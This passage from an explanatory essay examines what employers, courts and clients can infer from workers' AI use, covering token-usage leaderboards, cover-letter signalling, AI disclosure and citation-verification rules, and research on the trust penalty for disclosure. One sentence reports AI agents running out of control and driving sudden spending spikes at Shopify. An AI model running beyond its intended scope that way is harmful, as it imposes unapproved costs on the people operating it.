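Employees often did not know whether these numbers affected their reviews, but believing that they do is enough to make people inflate them. Amazon told staff that the numbers did not, but several told the Financial Times they thought managers looked at them anyway. Salesforce also tracks which teams have earned badges for AI training, with a link to see who has not. In 404 Media's *Salesforce’s Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies*, a spokesperson denied any connection with performance, while an employee said staff knew that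 AI usage "already is or will soon be tied to performance ratings."

Meta's head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a main focus of their 2026 reviews, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Impact is reasonable to assess, but a token count does not measure it. Huxiu also reports that 26 employees sued Meta after it laid off nearly 8,000 people in May. They allege that the company considered token use and AI activity in choosing whom to dismiss, and kept counting while people were on medical or parental leave. If so, some people scored low because they were on leave.

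### Why a number that anyone can produce stops showing effort

A signal of effort or ability works when people who lack that quality find it harder to produce. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees use AI well. Before the company ranks employees by how much they use AI, 12 of those 20 are heavy users, and so are 12 of the other 80. A heavy user then has a 50% chance of being one of the 20. After the ranking appears, employees who fear for their jobs start repeating prompts to raise their usage, and 18 of the 20 and 60 of the 80 become heavy users. A heavy user's chance of being one of the 20 falls to 18 in 78, or 23%, barely above the 20% chance for an employee picked at random.

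Roytburg connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An analyst quoted by SHRM compares token counts with IBM's old practice of judging engineers by lines of code, which led them to write bloated software. High use may also be a sign of anxiety. The Microsoft engineer who told Gergely about inflating token counts was fairly new to the company and worried about job security.

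*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a usage target can inflate query counts. A large medical device company required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees' counts bunched at exactly 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The company then cut the target to 100, branch by branch, so the researchers could compare branches that had changed with those that had not. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. If these figures share a baseline, the cut removed about 27 of every 31 repeated or off-task queries and about 3 of every 69 others.

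Monthly sales by the company's sales staff rose 7% after the cut. The time saved seems too small to explain the whole increase, since 60 fewer queries at a minute or two each would free only an hour or two a month. Employees may also have become less distracted, or the estimate may be too high. The evidence on padding is stronger, although some repeated queries were probably genuine attempts to get a better answer.

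### Cover letters after AI

Employers could once learn something about an applicant from a cover letter tailored to the job, because writing one took time and thought. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on an online job platform and found that before AI writing tools, tailored proposals signaled a worker's ability, and employers relied on them in hiring. Once AI made tailoring easy, it stopped being a reliable signal of ability.

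*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines data from Freelancer.com, which gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Part of it could be statistical, because when most letters are well tailored, differences in tailoring can explain less about who gets a callback. But employers also began to give more weight to applicants' work histories, which suggests that they had changed how they judged people.

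A well-tailored letter had become weak evidence of ability, whoever sent it, so these employers could discount such letters without thinking that AI users were lazy. Work histories are harder to produce on demand, but newcomers don't have them. Almog notes that newcomers already face substantial barriers on such platforms, and a carefully written letter used to be one way around those barriers.

### What would make either inference sound

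AI use is evidence against a worker only if careless or unskilled people use it noticeably more than others. The studies of who chooses to use AI found mostly weak links with character, and some found that organized people use it more. A better argument is that someone who does good work with AI may be unable to do it alone. That matters when the job requires the person to catch the AI's mistakes or to work without it. A manager can test for this by asking the worker to explain the code or the report, as a university can question a student about an essay.

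Heavy use should count in a worker's favor only if usage rises with useful work and workers have no reason to inflate it. A public ranking gives them a reason to inflate it, and even without a ranking, the link between usage and useful work is uncertain. Meta's technology chief has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. But that is one success chosen by an executive, and it leaves out anyone who spent as much and achieved little. Workers may also have good reasons for low use, such as doing a task that AI handles badly or being expert enough to work faster by hand.

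Judging the work itself avoids both inferences, though it takes longer and is less precise than it seems. In Almog's task, which had one right answer per image, a worker who was right 79% of the time on average could easily score between 73% and 85% on a batch of 50. Most jobs have no single right answer to check against, and some faults appear late. An engineer at Meta told Gergely that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some of the company's outages. Even so, the measures that consultants suggest tracking in the SHRM article, such as error rates and customer satisfaction, matter to the company, and an employee who improves them has usually helped it.

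Usage data can still help a manager decide where to look. Shopify's head of engineering talks to the biggest spenders to find out what they are building. He told Gergely that the staff with the highest cost per token had turned out to be doing in-depth work, which a ranking by total spending could miss. When someone's spending jumps within a day, the company also cuts off their access until they confirm it was deliberate. Some of those jumps came from AI agents running out of control.

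## Whether people must disclose AI use, and what happens when they do

Employers that log their staff's AI use don't need to ask about it, but judges, clients and editors mostly depend on what people tell them. Some courts, tribunals and journals now require a statement about using AI or about checking the work. Readers can draw different conclusions from the statement depending on what the rule requires.

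| Rule | Example | What it tells a reader if people comply | What breaking it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | The Fifth Circuit, which dropped its proposed AI rule in June 2024 | Nothing about AI, though the signature already vouches for a reasonable inquiry | Carelessness, if the signer did not check |
| General disclosure of AI use | Australia's Fair Work Commission, since October 20, 2026 | That the person used AI, and perhaps what for | Concealment, or ignorance of the rule or the software |
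| Verification certificate | Florida's state courts, since June 15, 2026 | That the signer claims the contents are accurate, whatever produced them | Carelessness, or dishonesty if the signer knew that nobody had checked |
| Testimony in the witness's own words | Witness statements at the Fair Work Commission | That the witness adopts the account | That the text is weak evidence of what the witness remembers |
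| Duty to answer truthfully when asked | Show-cause orders in US courts | Whatever the judge asked about, such as who checked the document and how | Dishonesty, if the person knew the answer was false |

### Certificates about AI and certificates about accuracy

The Fifth Circuit proposed but did not adopt a rule on lawyers' use of AI, according to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). The rule would have required lawyers to certify with every brief either that they had drafted it without generative AI, or that a human had reviewed all the AI-generated text for accuracy and approved it.

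That certificate would have covered only AI-generated text. In *Gutierrez*, where a paralegal had apparently attributed quotations to the wrong cases, the lawyer could have truthfully certified that nobody had used AI without correcting the errors.

An article in The Texas Lawbook argued that the proposal largely repeated existing duties and might lead to side disputes about the certificate. The Fifth Circuit's judges decided not to adopt it "at this time." Their *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings, and that "I used AI" would not excuse an offense. Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules* reports that Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called this a "wise choice" because existing rules already require diligence. The American Bar Association soon took a similar view of lawyers' duties in its Opinion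 512, and the Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* without an AI rule.

The Florida Supreme Court amended its rule on signatures so that anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." The requirement applies whether or not anyone used AI. LawSites' *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) reports that the court wanted one statewide rule to replace the orders that lower courts had issued. Judges can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a hearing.

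Under the Texas version, signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. In its official comment, the Texas Supreme Court (2026) explains that checking a filing matters whether or not AI was involved, and that the rule does not govern disagreements about how to interpret real cases. Judges would have to give signers a reasonable chance to respond before sanctioning them.

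California's proposal is broader. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add to the rule on candor a comment requiring lawyers to make sure that no authority they cite is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context." LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes six changes, including this one. After public consultation ended on May 4, the bar revised parts of the package in June but left this comment unchanged. Morris (2026) suggested further improvements on August 6 in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*. In October, Demir described both the Texas and the California measures as proposals.

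The difference in scope affects what a breach shows. Whether a case exists has a definite answer, so a breach of the Texas rule would be good evidence that the signer did not check. Lawyers who have read the same case often disagree about whether it was taken out of context, so a breach of the California standard could be an error of judgment by someone who did all the checking.

California's comment would also make checking citations part of the duty of candor. A lawyer who believed a fake case was real could then breach that duty without lying. Anyone who later saw a candor violation in the lawyer's disciplinary record might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the lawyer was dishonest. Florida avoids this problem by attaching the duty to the signature.

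A certificate that the authorities in a brief exist is useful mainly because it removes excuses. Someone who has signed one can hardly say later that they did not know they had to check. It can't make careless people careful, since someone who signs a brief without reading the cases will probably sign the certificate just as easily.

### The Australian rule

*Use of AI in Commission cases* (Fair Work Commission, 2026) sets out three requirements for anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case before Australia's workplace tribunal. *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they took effect on October 20. People must state in the document that they used AI and how. A person must check every fact, source and quotation, and the document must include a declaration that this was done. Witness statements must reflect the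 witness's own knowledge and words.

The Commission was responding to a workload that had grown by more than 70% in three years, an increase its president attributes mainly to AI, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). In research for the Commission, about 40% of the applicants surveyed had used generative AI. Commission members said they had identified it in 50% to 75% of cases in the six months to March 2026. The members' figure may be higher because some applicants did not admit using AI, some members saw it where there was none, or the other party in a case used it.

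AI use is so common that merely stating that someone used it does little to distinguish one document from another. The March draft of the Fair Work Commission's *Guidance Note* (2026) would have accepted the single sentence "GenAI was used in preparing this document." The final version improves on this by also requiring people to explain how they used it. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) lists common uses that people must disclose, including legal research, translation, transcribing speech and organizing evidence. Readers can then look up the cases if AI did the research, or ask for an interpreter if it translated a witness's account.

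Lawyers and other professional representatives must also link to every case they cite. These links are better evidence of checking than a signed statement, which is easy to sign even if it is false. The other side can click a link to confirm that the case exists, though a working link to the right decision doesn't show that the lawyer read it.

The Commission does not accept a check by another AI tool. This rule is stricter than the evidence on checking software supports for citations to nonexistent cases, which good software now catches easily. It makes more sense for facts and evidence, because only someone who knows what happened can say whether the document describes it correctly.

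The Law Council of Australia's *Guidance Note* submission warns that AI-assisted statements might not be in the witness's own words and so might give a misleading account. Despite the own-words requirement, the final rule lets a witness use AI to edit or help prepare a statement, as long as AI doesn't create the factual content and the witness checks the result. *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) quotes two employment lawyers who see a possible contradiction between requiring a witness's own words and permitting AI help, and who fear that people without lawyers may read only the part that permits AI.

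A reader can therefore conclude that the witness has adopted the words, but not that the witness chose them. The same two lawyers suggest returning to spoken evidence, which the London tribunal used for its Greek-speaking witness.

### Asking a direct question

Judges don't need a general disclosure rule if they use show-cause orders, which let them question only the people whose work gives them reason for doubt. The answers are also better evidence than routine statements, because someone who answers a specific question falsely can't easily claim to have overlooked a form.

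Everyone who fills in the Fair Work Commission's new forms is asked about AI use, at least in cases about individual workers' rights. The *Exposure draft* (2026) of the AI section tells applicants, "You must tell us if you used GenAI." Leaving the answer blank is stronger evidence of concealment than not mentioning AI use when no one asked, although someone filling in a long form may still miss the question.

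Michael Byrnes, an employment lawyer, told McNamara that some applicants "deny it point-blank" when the Commission asks whether they used AI, even when their use is evident. If he is right that they used it, those denials are good evidence of dishonesty. But schools have found that an AI-like style is a poor basis for deciding that a denial is false. A question the person can answer with evidence, such as "where did you find this case?", avoids much of that difficulty.

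### What disclosure costs

People who disclose that they used AI are trusted less, which researchers call the disclosure penalty. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In each experiment, disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person or firm. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when ads disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

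Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. Frequent AI users also penalized disclosure, though people with a positive view of technology did so slightly less. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to the abstract of *The transparency dilemma*, their full report of the experiments, so requiring everyone to disclose does not remove the stigma.

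Other research suggests that careful wording may help. Sahebi and colleagues found no significant penalty for a work email that AI had only refined. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, cite an earlier study in which the penalty for AI-labeled content disappeared once readers learned that AI had played a limited part. The results probably differ because of the task and how strongly the label makes readers think of a machine, so people can't count on a reassuring phrase to protect them.

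In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the person admitted it. Long and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,500 US adults in December 2024. Participants saw four social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw an explicit denial, some saw nothing about AI, and some were told only afterwards that AI had generated them. As far as the researchers knew, humans had made all the posts, so only participants' beliefs about them differed.

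Early disclosure made the posts less credible, and participants learned 17% less from them. Late disclosure did not reduce learning in this way, but it damaged trust in the CDC more and made the agency seem less transparent. An organization therefore has a reason to disclose early if it cares most about its reputation, but a reason not to disclose if it cares most about getting its message across.

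Long and colleagues also found that participants did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. The posts were not AI-made, so this shows what readers assumed about professional-looking posts, not how well they can spot AI. Readers may be more suspicious now than they were in 2024. As long as they assume a person wrote anything unlabeled, people who say nothing about AI may get credit for work they didn't do.

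### Why people lose trust after an admission

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), argue that disclosing AI use makes a person's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less appropriate in its setting. They divide this judgment into three parts. Using AI may seem unusual, suggest that the person is not committed to the job, and make the work seem less authentically theirs.

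They first asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who reveals that she uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate. Their written answers included phrases such as "taking the easy route" and "isn't something that is common practice." The answers fell into the three predicted categories, but the questions encouraged this. For example, the researchers defined one kind of legitimacy as being seen as "common practice," and people then wrote about whether AI was common practice.

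In a second experiment, researchers varied whether a person disclosed AI use. Disclosure made the person's conduct seem less typical, which went along with lower ratings for commitment and authenticity, and then with less trust. A further experiment found the same pattern. The evidence that disclosure lowers trust is strong because the researchers assigned disclosure at random. They did not randomize the steps in between, so the order of those steps depends more on their theory.

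Whether it is reasonable to think less of someone who discloses AI use depends on the reason. Doubts about the person's commitment are mostly mistaken, because AI use alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Doubts about authenticity are more reasonable when the work is supposed to be personal. If people object partly because AI use seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes common, though Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether it will.

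Readers also seem to give people little credit for admitting AI use, even though volunteering a fact that will make others trust them less is evidence of candor. Schilke told Ober that the penalty for what a person reveals can outweigh the benefit of being candid.

### When hiding pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader's trust in someone is 100 when the reader does not suspect AI, 80 after the person discloses it, and 40 after someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *p*, then:

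expected trust from hiding = 100 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* = 100 − 60*p*

expected trust from disclosing = 80

Hiding gives the better result when 60*p* is less than 20, or when the chance of exposure is below one third. In general, the break-even chance is the trust lost by disclosing divided by the trust lost by exposure. The 80 for disclosure is close to Schilke and Reimann's results, but the 40 for exposure is a guess, and the break-even chance depends heavily on it. If exposure left trust at 70, hiding would give the better result until the chance of exposure reached two thirds.

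A rule can make honesty the better choice by raising the chance of exposure above the break-even point, or by lowering that point.

| What changes | No AI suspected | After disclosure | After exposure | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| Readers mind disclosure less | 100 | 95 | 40 | 8% |
| Exposure costs everything | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
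| Readers stop assuming that silence means no AI | 85 | 80 | 40 | 11% |

Reducing the trust people lose by disclosing works best here, because penalties alone have to be very large when exposure is unlikely. If the chance of exposure were 5%, the loss from exposure would have to exceed 400 points, nearly seven times the original loss, to outweigh the 20 points lost by disclosing. Since trust can't fall below zero, fines or other penalties would have to supply the rest.

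The Commission has tried to encourage people to disclose AI use and deter them from hiding it. People who break the rules risk having their documents ignored, paying the other side's costs or losing the case, and knowingly giving the Commission false information is a crime with a maximum sentence of 12 months in prison. Elachi and colleagues explain that compliant AI use will not in itself affect how the Commission judges the merits of a case. This assurance binds only the Commission, so an applicant may still fear what their employer or a future one will think.

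The chance of exposure is the hardest part to change. Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement with AI detectors could motivate people to comply. But a detector that wrongly flags human writing would also make people distrust honest writers, who could not prevent this by disclosing because they would have no AI use to disclose.

Careful users have the most to gain from hiding their AI use. People usually discover unchecked AI use through its errors, so suppose that a careful user faces a 5% chance of exposure and a careless one faces 50%. By hiding, the careful user can expect trust of 97 and the careless user only 70. If disclosure earned trust between those two figures and both acted purely on the numbers, only the careless user would disclose, and readers would be right to treat disclosure as a sign of carelessness. Careless people probably underestimate their risk, so the result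 would be less extreme, but under a voluntary system careful users would still give up the most trust by disclosing. A verification certificate takes a careful user almost no extra work, because they have already done the checking.

The longer a relationship lasts, the stronger the case for disclosing AI use. Someone who hides it in ten documents, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure, has a 40% chance of being exposed at least once. Their expected trust falls to 76, below the 80 they would have if they disclosed once at the start. All these calculations cover only reputation, though, and many people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, as most of Köbis and colleagues' participants did when they reported their own die rolls.

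### Freelancers who wait to be asked

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers about disclosing AI use to clients. The largest group, 39%, disclosed it only if the client asked. Another 12% disclosed it from the start, and 7% said they would not disclose it. The rest decided case by case or mentioned AI while stressing that they remained in control of the work.

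Most workers who kept quiet about using AI did so because they thought it was too ordinary to mention, not out of fear. One compared disclosing it to discussing with a boss which email software to use. Many also assumed that clients already knew. In the researchers' surveys, nearly two-thirds of workers believed that clients could usually recognize AI-assisted work, but clients rated their own ability only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. Of the clients, 25.9% expected workers to bring up AI use themselves, while 8.6% of workers said they would.

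These freelancers' silence is weak evidence of dishonesty. A freelancer whose client never asked has not concealed anything by saying nothing, unless they had agreed to disclose. A client who finds out later may feel deceived, but often the two just had different ideas of what was normal. A freelancer who would lie when asked is dishonest, and a client can find out whether theirs would by asking.

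Some freelancers did weigh the risk of being found out. One said it was better to ask for forgiveness because the advantages of AI "just outweigh the cons so much." Long relationships also matter less in freelance work, since a worker who loses one client can look for another contract.

Hwang and colleagues showed 100 other workers AI policies that clients had written. Workers often took a ban as a reason to stay silent, because disclosing AI use would mean admitting they had broken the rule. Clients who banned AI still expected workers to tell them about violations. Workers were more willing to disclose under policies that encouraged AI, but most clients who allowed it for some tasks did not think disclosure necessary. The workers were only predicting their own behavior, but their answers are consistent with weighing the consequences of disclosure, since a ban makes admitting AI use much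 riskier.

### Journals and their authors

Academic journals have one of the older general disclosure rules, but there is little reason to expect good compliance. An author who discloses AI use risks making a worse impression on editors and reviewers, who may not use AI themselves, and an author who says nothing is unlikely to be caught. Yin found that journals catch only a fraction of citations to nonexistent works, so they will rarely detect AI use that polished a paragraph without leaving an error.

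Compliance is also hard to measure. Researchers can easily count the papers that disclose AI use, but to calculate a compliance rate they also need to know how many authors who disclosed nothing used AI in a way the journal's rule covers. They can estimate AI use across thousands of papers from changes in vocabulary, but these estimates reveal little about any single author. The estimates also don't distinguish drafting with a chatbot from using one to correct English, which some journals may not require authors to disclose. A low disclosure rate is therefore good evidence that a rule isn't working, but poor evidence that a particular author who disclosed nothing was dishonest.

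Schilke and Reimann's 2026 paper includes a useful disclosure. They state that ChatGPT scored the written answers in their first study, describe how they reviewed its keywords and scores, and link to the data and the keyword list. Readers can use these details to decide how far to trust the scores and to repeat the scoring with people, which they couldn't do if Schilke and Reimann had said only that AI assisted with the research.

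### Whether everyone should have to disclose

The argument for a general disclosure rule is that readers can interpret a document better, and check it more efficiently, if they know how it was produced. In the earlier invented example, lawyers used AI for 620 of 1,000 briefs, including 80 of the 100 that nobody checked. If every AI user disclosed it, a court that could examine only 620 briefs would find 80 of the unchecked ones by choosing the AI-assisted briefs and about 62 by choosing at random. This modest gain would disappear if nearly everyone used AI or if many users did not disclose it. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* mentions another federal district in Texas where lawyers must state AI use on a brief's first page, where a judge will at least see it.

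One argument against requiring disclosure is that it also lowers readers' opinion of careful users. A lawyer who had AI suggest a clearer order for a brief and then checked every line would carry the same label as one who filed a chatbot's draft unread. If readers think less of both, they will be unfair to the careful lawyer and still not know whose citations to check.

A general disclosure rule also changes what readers can infer from a missing disclosure. Suppose people used AI for 600 of 1,000 documents. If 90% of them disclosed it, 460 documents would carry no disclosure, and 13% of those would involve AI. If only half disclosed it, the share would be 43%. A reader who took a missing disclosure as a denial would often be wrong in the second case, and might accuse someone of lying who didn't know the rule applied. People who wrote without AI would also come under suspicion, because their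 documents would carry no disclosure either.

The most lasting problem is that AI is becoming part of ordinary software. The Commission exempts people who use AI only to check spelling or grammar or to format a document, but a program that corrects grammar may also rewrite a paragraph. The March draft also exempted legal research software that finds existing content, although such products now include AI features that write answers. Freelancers and clients disagreed about even simple cases. Freelancers consistently considered using AI to draft an email minor, while clients considered it major if the email went to a customer.

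Hwang and colleagues suggest matching the disclosure to the use. People would not have to report minor uses, would add a brief note when AI supported the work, would summarize the process when AI contributed substantially, and would need advance approval for fully automated work. This would spare careful users much of the stigma, but someone still has to decide what counts as minor. The freelancers' answers suggest that clients would need to give examples from the job itself, and that workers who had seen explicit policies before would understand them better.
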